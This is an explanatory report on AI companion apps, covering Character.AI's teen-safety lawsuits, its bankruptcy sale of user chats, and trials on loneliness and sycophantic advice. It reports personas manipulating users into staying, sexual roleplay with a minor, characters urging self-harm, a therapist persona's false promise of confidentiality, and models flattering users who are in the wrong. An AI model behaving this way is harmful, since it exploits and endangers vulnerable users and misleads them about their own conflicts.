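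Training on feedback or engagement could therefore combine all three causes. Suppose a model imitates a clingy lover in a few of its farewells, and users write back out of curiosity or annoyance. A company that trains the model to get more replies will then make such farewells more common, even if nobody there intended to manipulate anyone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Counting replies measures only what people want now, which the paper distinguishes from what they want on reflection, as when a smoker who is trying to quit asks for a cigarette.

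Researchers could easily remove some of the uncertainty by sending the same goodbyes to an app's underlying model with and without the company's instructions. Companies could also publish what they train their models to maximise. For now, the evidence that business design is to blame is strongest for sexual paywalls. The jealous threats look more like imitation, and the cause of the farewells is still unknown. Whatever the original cause, a company is responsible if it learns that its personas pressure people to stay and leaves them that way because doing so is profitable.

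### Designing farewells, escalation and payment

A good farewell is easy to write. The neutral one in the experiment wished the participant a calm and peaceful day and asked for nothing. A persona with something to add could include it in the farewell or save it for the next conversation. Companies could repeat the audit before each release, since it needs only a few hundred scripted goodbyes. On platforms where users write the characters, the operator could instruct every character to accept a goodbye and let people who enjoy dramatic exits turn that rule off. But if a goodbye suggests the user may be suicidal, the persona should not simply let them go.

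Reminders that the persona is an AI would probably help less. The woman who received the suicide threat already knew it was one. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know this and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially.

Chen and Hiniker also recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. One model is the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset many children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. A companion's story could end in a similarly happy way, so that users need not feel they have abandoned it.

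Chen and Hiniker suggest preventing unwanted escalation by having a persona match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. Only the user should be able to turn a friendship into a romance. Namvarpour and colleagues propose firm limits that the app remembers and a safeword that always stops a scene. Because Replika's model often ignored such wishes, the app should enforce them with separate software that checks each message before the user sees it. The researchers also recommend regular questions about whether the user is comfortable. These would be useful before a scene becomes more intimate, but if too frequent, they could become another way to prolong the conversation.

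Payment should be separate from the relationship. A persona should not sell anything, and users should know the price of romantic features before they form an attachment. Charging by the month instead of by the message would remove the company's incentive to have the companion start quarrels, though the company would still want to prevent cancellations. Hiniker and colleagues go further and say that companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment. They also suggest replacing the single companion with a changing team of chatbots, so that users become less attached to any one. That might protect new users, but it would take away the continuity that many people value most, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

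## Character.AI: teenagers, lawsuits and bankruptcy

The persona that threatened suicide when its 21-year-old user wanted to break up ran on Character.AI, where many users were still at school. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, founded the company in 2021, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Chats with its user-made characters are open-ended roleplay in which the user and the model take turns making up the story. People talk with a character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

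Character.AI appealed to teenagers for several reasons. Many already read or wrote stories about characters from films, games and books, and on the platform they could talk to those characters. *More than a Chatbot* (Bryant, 2025), a student's account, describes young people who build characters and stories there and also confide in the characters. A 14-year-old could try out a romance without being laughed at by a classmate. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the founders spoke openly of letting users decide what the service was for. Users created characters to serve as friends, therapists and lovers. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belong to registered minors. The true number may be higher,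 because a child can give a false date of birth.

### What Sewell Setzer's mother alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google in federal court. No jury tested the allegations in her amended complaint, filed in November 2024.

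Garcia alleged that Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and came to spend much of his time with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The character told him that it loved him, took part in sexual roleplay and once asked him to take no interest in other women. Within about two months, she said, he had become withdrawn, spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school's junior basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. Garcia also alleged that the character had brought up suicide with him, and that in their last exchange it urged him to "come home".

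Her complaint describes three things that people do to one another: pursuing a romance with a child as an adult, isolating the child from family and friends, and encouraging dependence. The allegations about romance are the most direct, because the messages themselves would be evidence. An adult who sent them to a 14-year-old could go to prison, and claiming that they were fiction would be a poor defence. As with coercive control, the comparison with grooming fits the messages the boy allegedly received but not the model that produced them, because the model had no motive.

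Isolation is harder to establish. A groomer may ask for secrecy or turn a child against their parents, but a teenager can also withdraw because they are absorbed in a game or already depressed. The family of a 17-year-old made a stronger allegation of this kind in a related Texas suit, claiming that after he complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

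As for dependence, Sewell's alleged distress when he was apart from the character resembles one of the four marks of attachment. The journal entry goes further than the adults' ratings of sadness in the British trial, because he believed the character suffered too. If he really believed this, he was not simply playing, at least by then. A 14-year-old may also find it harder than an adult to distinguish a character's feelings from a model's text, though one boy's journal can't show how common that is.

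### The company's defence and the 2025 ruling

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the characters' messages were expression, like music, games or online forums, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*). American courts had rejected similar suits against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. The company's lawyers warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). The company also said it cared deeply about users' safety and pointed to the child safeguards and suicide-prevention resources it had announced on the day Garcia sued.

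Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open for the company to argue again with more evidence. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the characters' messages. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists claims for product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress, of which Conway rejected only the last. Garcia could also pursue Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

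Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about ideas that the characters expressed. A family can therefore sue over the company letting a 14-year-old into a sexual roleplay, for example, without the court having to decide whether the character's sentences are speech, like those in a novel.

FIRE complained that Conway had given the free-speech question only a cursory analysis, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. The article points out that characters communicate with users in words, and a government that could punish any chatbot's answers at will would have great power over what people read. But nobody at the company chose the sentences Sewell received, or read them before he did, so it is unclear whose expression the law would be protecting. Neither argument would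 have settled the case alone, since the First Amendment doesn't protect everything people say to children either.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with others from Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, for undisclosed sums. No higher court considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The question remains open because a trial judge's ruling on an early motion doesn't bind other courts.

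### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

At trial, Garcia would have had to show that a defect in the app or the company's carelessness more likely than not caused her son's death. American courts usually ask first whether the death would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether it was foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

Chat logs can help show whether the app caused Sewell's death, but they can't settle the question. They record what the character wrote and when, which is far more than most families have after a suicide, but not what Sewell would have done without the app. His decline followed his first use of it, which is consistent with the app harming him, but a boy who was becoming ill for other reasons might also have turned to a character who was always available. According to the complaint itself, a therapist diagnosed him with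 anxiety and a mood disorder in late 2023. That would not necessarily excuse the company, because a product can cause a death by making an existing illness worse, but the defence could have offered the jury his illness as another explanation.

Research on other users could not have filled this gap. The British trial included only adults, and even a perfect study of teenagers would measure average risk and could not show what caused a particular death.

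Foreseeability is another difficulty. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person. Garcia's best evidence on this point was probably the alleged earlier messages about suicide. The words "come home" could be an ordinary line in a love story, and a model given only the last few messages might well continue the scene. But if a user has already written about wanting to die, the company can foresee the danger and have separate software interrupt the story. It is much easier to prove that the company should have done this than to prove that a character "encouraged" anything.

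A court would also have to decide who is legally responsible for the character. The character is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Another user may have written its description, the company ran the model and set the rules, and Garcia argued that Google had helped to build the technology. In a separate suit, the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its two founders as defendants.

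That suit is a state enforcement action. Such actions usually rest on consumer-protection law, under which a state can win by proving unfair or deceptive business practices, without proving that they caused a particular death. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that a newly unredacted version of the suit alleges that in 2025 characters called a user a "whale" and told them to starve themselves. Some of the conversations allegedly involved children. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards. This is mildly reassuring about the current app but is weak evidence about the 2025 conversations.

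### The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended chats, and the change took effect on 25 November. Minors could still use other parts of the platform. The company called these steps "extraordinary" and said they were, in many respects, more conservative than those of its competitors.

Members of a youth council that advises ConnectSafely, an online-safety organisation, predicted that young users would react to the cut-off with grief, confusion and anger, according to Bryant. The California Department of Public Health (2025) thought that young people might have "mixed reactions" and publicised mental health services beforehand. Nobody seems to have published figures on what followed. Some teenagers may have mourned a character, as Replika's users did, while others may have moved to an app with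 weaker safeguards, claimed to be adults or spent the time on something else.

Character.AI could have measured the ban's effects by surveying 17- and 18-year-old users before and after 25 November. The two groups are otherwise very similar, but the ban applied only to the 17-year-olds. The Replika update left no such natural comparison group. The survey could have shown how much distress the ban caused and whether sleep, schoolwork or friendships improved. Users' false ages would have made the comparison less precise but still useful.

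The ban also gave users about four weeks' notice, far more than Replika's or Soulmate's users had. But it ended relationships that the company had spent years making easy to form. *No license required*, a 2026 report by U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America on AI companions as mental health support, says Character.AI "makes building emotional connections with chatbots easy". If the company had kept romance and therapist characters away from children from the start, the ban would have taken less away from them.

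### Bankruptcy and auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells what it owns. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, it was spending more to run the platform than the platform earned, according to Dupré. Investors had once valued the business at more than $1 billion, and Google had put in $2.7 billion in 2024.

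*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's notice to users, said that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. It directed anyone who needed support to a page called "Resources You Can Turn To". The notice did not use the word grief, but offering this support suggests that the company expected some users to be distressed by a closure. The company also told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Its answer about chats did not mention that a buyer might acquire them.

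Disney offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. The app, brand, models and user accounts needed another buyer. On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the bid only if the backer was disclosed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

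The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the results the next day. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December, neither sale was final. Both need the court's approval, and the court had moved its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December.

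The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer in such a sale normally gets the business without the seller's old liabilities, and people with claims against the seller share the proceeds. A family that sued now over a chat from 2024 would therefore probably have to join the other creditors, so the families who settled in January seem to have done so at a good time. The sale also weakens liability as a way to make companion apps safer, because the characters can stay in use under a new owner while the company liable for them runs out of money.

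### Intimate conversations as an asset

When a company goes bankrupt, its property, including its customer database, goes towards paying its creditors. Character.AI's database contains sexual roleplay and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm. It links these to users' profiles, IP addresses and location data, and to the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged. Garcia (2025) had told the US Senate a year earlier that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A buyer could use such a profile to keep a character consistent, but could also use it to train models or target advertisements, or resell it.

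*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Character.AI therapist persona told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." This imitates a therapist's promise of confidentiality, but no professional stood behind it. Although the persona itself can't break the promise, whoever owns the server can. A human therapist who closes a practice still owes patients confidentiality. Friends do sometimes betray secrets, but a friend who goes bankrupt does not have to hand them to a creditor.

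US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, it can sell the information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed to advise on the sale. Much therefore depends on the policy's wording. California's attorney general pointed to the policy's statement that "we do not sell" personal information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), while the company argued that the same policy allowed a transfer. Both could be right, because many policies promise not to trade in data but allow it to be transferred with the whole business, a distinction few 14-year-olds would have noticed.

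In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. They and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract the company then drew up for buyers contained none of the nine conditions.

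By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It asked the court to reject the terms of the Smirks and Pangs bid or, at the least, to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale. It also wanted the platform's new owner bound by the safeguards in state consumer and chatbot laws. The proposed terms would not have required a buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department.

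The company has since made some concessions. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' chats will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and histories, and the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It adds that the new owner is committed to high privacy standards, though a press release is a weaker guarantee than a court order.

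Excluding minors' accounts doesn't exclude everything that minors wrote. Someone who was 15 in 2023 is an adult now, so their chats from that year are in an adult's account. Chats by children who lied about their age are also in accounts listed as adults'. The states' objection addressed the first problem by covering chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age today. Deleting chats would not fully solve the problem either, because a model trained on them keeps what it learned. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data behind its models.

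The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, offers a partial precedent. Its founder's new organisation bought the business and its data for $305 million in 2025. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia accepted the sale, partly because they did not regard a buyer led by the founder as a real outsider, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). Other states still objected. The court had an ombudsman's report when it ruled in *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), 23andMe's name in the case. Smirks and Pangs has no existing relationship with Character.AI's users, so the argument that persuaded the 17 states does not apply.

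The winning bid, which also covered the brand, the app and the models, comes to about $1.70 for each American account not registered to a minor. This suggests that buyers did not value the chats highly. The chats may be worth much more to a user, because without them a character the user has talked to for a year can't draw on their past conversations. Deleting everything is the simplest way to protect users' privacy, but it would cause the kind of loss that Soulmate's users mourned.

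Asking each user would avoid most of this conflict. The seller could hold the chats back, let users transfer their own when they next log in, and delete the rest after a few months. But the opening bid from Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order that moved the chats without further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). If users had to agree, the database might shrink, so a buyer would pay less for it and creditors would lose the difference. Companies could prevent the problem earlier by storing chats on the user's device or encrypting them so that only the user can open them, though a company that can't read a chat can't easily notice that a child is in danger. Until companies do this, their characters should not promise to keep users' secrets.

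## Trials of how AI relationships affect human ones

Sewell Setzer's history can't show whether Character.AI made him withdraw from other people, but experiments with many people give better evidence of whether chatbots have this effect. If researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else, the groups should be about equally lonely at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot. When people choose for themselves, lonelier people may be more likely to choose a chatbot, so its users could be lonelier than other people even if it had no effect on them. This problem, called selection, affects much of the evidence on companionship.

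### Relief after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, reports the results most favourable to companion apps. Replika's chief executive and her investors had told the researchers that people used the app because they were lonely, and that it helped. Reviews of companion apps gave some support for this, though people who write reviews may not be typical users. In an experiment, talking to an AI companion then reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than the other activities tested.

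However, the benefit was immediate, and a pleasant conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an hour without reducing their loneliness over the month.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether daily conversations have a lasting effect. Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random. Some texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and express care. The rest wrote one sentence a day about their lives.

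According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, students who texted a peer became about 9% less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot Sam ended the two weeks as lonely as those who wrote the daily sentence. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) helps reconcile the two experiments. It reports that students' negative moods eased straight after texting either partner, so Sam helped much as a person did in the short term, but only the students with a human partner were less lonely at the end.

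Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy can't explain why it failed. But the students showed Sam far less empathy than they showed one another, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to lunch or a study group. At the end of the trial, a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details, while very few of those paired with Sam kept chatting with it.

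The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the texting itself. Most of the students were only mildly lonely, so the trial provides little evidence about severely isolated people, who might benefit more from a fellow student's company or might find it too daunting to accept.

### Trials lasting three and four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, a broader measure of social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their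 relationships.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. A large benefit or harm over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After a week, the Replika group wanted these more, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but was not significant after three. If Replika had met people's need for company, its users should have wanted company less than the word-game group. Perhaps daily conversation reminded them of the company they lacked, which could be useful if it led them to ring a friend.

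Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on anthropomorphism. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. The researchers conclude that anthropomorphism is one way chatbots affect people's social lives. But they did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed, and they found a weaker correlation (0.33) between the same ratings among the people playing word games. Some participants may simply give high ratings to everything, which could produce a correlation in both groups. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also scored no differently on the social health scale.

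Lonelier participants were no more likely than others to see Replika as humanlike, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that loneliness leads people to attribute minds to machines. Participants who said on the first day that they wanted company were more likely to see it as humanlike, so a passing wish for someone to talk to may matter more than long-standing loneliness.

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the largest of these trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether it communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Neither the mode of communication nor the type of conversation had a significant effect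 on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the comparison shows only that the voice and the topic made little difference. Chatbots themselves could still affect these outcomes.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The trial was randomised, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so selection could explain this result as easily as it could in a survey. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are having a bad month.

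### Which comes first

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, questioned more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% in each round had recently used a chatbot socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one round tended to use chatbots more in the next, four months later, and those who used chatbots more in one round tended to feel more isolated in the next.

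Feeling isolated in June can't cause someone to use a chatbot in February, but a third factor could cause both. Someone whose health is slowly failing might start confiding in a chatbot in February and see less of their friends by June, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as a breakup or a move, but a gradual decline is harder to capture in a list of events.

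The result also depends on the measure of loneliness. It appeared with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that the broader measure reflects a more stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months of chatting would hardly change.

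Measurement error could also explain this result. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so it may miss some of the isolation that people already felt. If isolated people also use chatbots more, chatbot use will then seem to predict isolation that was already there. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

Other surveys have found different results. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students in three rounds. Those who felt more supported by AI later reported less loneliness, but also more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. In a survey of 404 regular companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, problematic use and the size of a person's social network were related to it. A review, *Human-like conversational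 agents as social partners*, concludes that researchers have documented AI displacing human contact in some groups but have not yet measured this causal effect across the population.

### Self-disclosure and well-being

Self-disclosure between people is usually associated with closeness and higher well-being. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Each participant took one survey, and 237 also donated their chats.

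About 12% of the users, some 130 people, said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. They had lower well-being than the other users, with a coefficient of −0.48, almost the same as that for being single (−0.47). After controlling for the size of people's social networks, the companionship coefficient was only −0.22. That model also left out how intensively people used chatbots, so network size may not explain the whole change. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap reflects who seeks companionship from chatbots, not an effect of using them.

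The users who sought companionship also differed from the rest in how disclosure related to well-being. Among the rest, each standard deviation of extra disclosure went with 0.08 more well-being. Adding the difference between the groups, −0.38, gives the figure for those seeking companionship:

0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Zhang and colleagues note that confiding in a character may lower well-being, or that people who are already struggling may have more to confide. The donated chats make the second explanation plausible. In the conversations with the most disclosure, 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Someone with suicidal thoughts is likely to report low well-being whether they tell a character, a friend or nobody. The survey didn't compare confiding in a character with confiding in a person, so it can't show that telling a friend would have been better.

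The pattern also depends on how companionship users are defined. When Zhang and colleagues instead counted people who described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", as about half did, the difference in how disclosure related to well-being was no longer significant.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which announced the study's publication in a Nature journal, contradicts the paper's coefficients when it reports that intense chatbot use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The coefficients imply that for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, each one-standard-deviation increase in intensity went with 0.36 more well-being, compared with 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger than average. Among those who mainly wanted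 companionship, intensity had almost no association with well-being (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

These figures don't show that heavy use is good for isolated people either. The measure of intensity includes taking pride in using chatbots, so it partly reflects enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic about most things.

### Advice about a quarrel

A chatbot could also affect relationships through what it says about the other people in a user's life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 language models take the user's side. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the writer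 of every post they selected, but the models approved of the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from Reddit and read one reply from an adviser. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a reply or model that either endorsed what they had done (sycophantic) or did not (critical). Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

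| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | Participants | Feeling in the right (sycophantic minus critical) | Willingness to repair (sycophantic minus critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

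The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is the closest to ordinary use, but half a point on a seven-point scale is still a substantial change for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues also had participants write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference is due to flattery. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. An apology also isn't always right. The researchers asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have been correct to think that the other person owed them an apology. The experiments also measured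 intentions and drafts, and didn't follow participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

To compare AI with a human, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the replies, although AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A flattering friend would presumably have the same effect, but friends flatter less often, and may know the other person in the quarrel or have to see them socially.

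The warm tone made no significant difference to either judgement, so a company can't solve the problem by making a model sound more formal. The content of the replies may matter more, since sycophantic ones were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Companies have little commercial reason to change this, because participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more inclined to return to the model that wrote them.

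Agreement may also strengthen beliefs over time. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study of such feedback loops by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, with a slight bias towards sad. A model trained on their answers had a stronger bias, and new participants who saw the model's answers came to lean towards sad too. Seeing other people's answers did not have this effect.

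Judging one's own family is very different from judging strangers' faces, but a companion could produce a similar loop in a different way. Suppose a user suspects that her sister dislikes her. A sycophantic companion agrees, stores the suspicion in its notes and mentions it the next time the sister forgets to call. This feels like a second opinion to the user, although the companion is only repeating her own. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people more when they considered the adviser objective.

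### Whether rudeness carries over

Parents and critics of voice assistants have long had a different worry, that people who order a machine about will come to treat other people the same way. Someone who insults a chatbot every evening might, with practice, find it easier to snap at a colleague the next day. Venting anger at the chatbot might instead make them gentler with the colleague, an idea psychologists call catharsis. Or they might keep the two separate, as people who shoot strangers in video games do, and treat the colleague as before.

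In experiments where angry people hit a punchbag, they generally became no calmer and sometimes became more aggressive. Catharsis is therefore a weak defence of abusing chatbots, though typing insults is not the same as hitting something.

Research on children gives some support to the idea that people keep their habits with AI separate from their habits with other people. In a 2021 experiment by Hiniker and colleagues, a talking character taught children aged 5 to 10 to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. When a parent later spoke slowly, most of the children said "bungo" to them, but few said it to a researcher. The habit carried over to people, but the children seemed to judge who would accept it. "Bungo" is also harmless, and a child who has learned to shout at Alexa may be less careful. Amazon has offered parents a setting that makes Alexa thank children for saying "please". Parents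 presumably want their children to be polite to people, and the setting may only teach them to be polite to Alexa.

A machine might also affect how people treat one another without anybody being rude to it. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Kim and McGill in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. One explanation is that seeing a machine as more human makes people seem a little more like machines. If so, requiring people to be polite to robots would not help, and might make the problem worse by encouraging them to see robots as human. However, an experiment with a single video is weak evidence about the effects of talking to a companion for years.

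None of the trials of companion use asked anyone to abuse a chatbot, and the researchers who counted insults on Chatbot Arena did not follow the users afterwards. To test whether abuse carries over to people, a trial would need to change how much users abuse chatbots and track how they treat others. Researchers could recruit people who already swear at chatbots, ask a random half to stop for a month, and have housemates or colleagues rate each participant's behaviour every week without knowing which group the participant is in.

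If abusing a chatbot is practice for mistreating people, those who continued should become harsher than those who stopped, and the gap should widen with time. The gap should also be larger when the chatbot has a name and a voice, because abusing it is then more like abusing a person. If the abuse is catharsis, those who stopped should be harder to live with, mainly on days when something had made them angry. If people keep their treatment of chatbots separate from their treatment of people, the groups should not differ. But the groups could also look the same because practice and catharsis cancel each other out, so researchers would need to compare angry days with calm ones before concluding that people keep the two kinds of treatment separate.

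The month also matters because a person who has just been shouting may be irritable for a while, whatever they were shouting at. Measuring behaviour ten minutes after an outburst would be cheaper, but it could capture this passing mood and would show little about whether the person had formed a habit.

### Sending users back to other people

If human company relieves loneliness better than a chatbot does, an AI companion might do the most good by helping its users find human company. The clearest evidence that this can work is a 2026 experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for an unrelated task. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how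 to begin.

Rehearsing with the AI did not affect participants' ratings of how the real conversation went, although an endlessly agreeable partner might be expected to make the real conversation disappointing. The people they spoke to might have rated it differently. Given Cheng and colleagues' results, designers should worry that an AI that helps someone start a difficult conversation could also send them into it convinced that they are right. Having the AI ask how the other person would describe the disagreement might reduce that risk, but neither experiment tested such a question on its own.

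Rehearsal only helps people who have somebody to talk to. For the others, an app could introduce its users to one another, which is roughly what Li and colleagues did with their students. The human pairs in that trial were in effect a successful test of such a service. But the students were at the same university and in the same stage of life, and had met under supervision. An app that paired lonely strangers across a country would have to deal with fraud and harassment, and the pairs might never meet in person. Users would also spend less time on the app once they had made friends.

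Stanford HAI reports that Zhang and Zhao are considering limits on use, and referrals to human support when a chat suggests that the user needs it. A limit should help if heavy use makes people lonelier, but if loneliness drives heavy use, a limit would take away some comfort and leave the cause untouched. The surveys don't settle which is true. A company could test this by limiting use for a random half of its heaviest users and asking all of them, some months later, how often they had seen friends.

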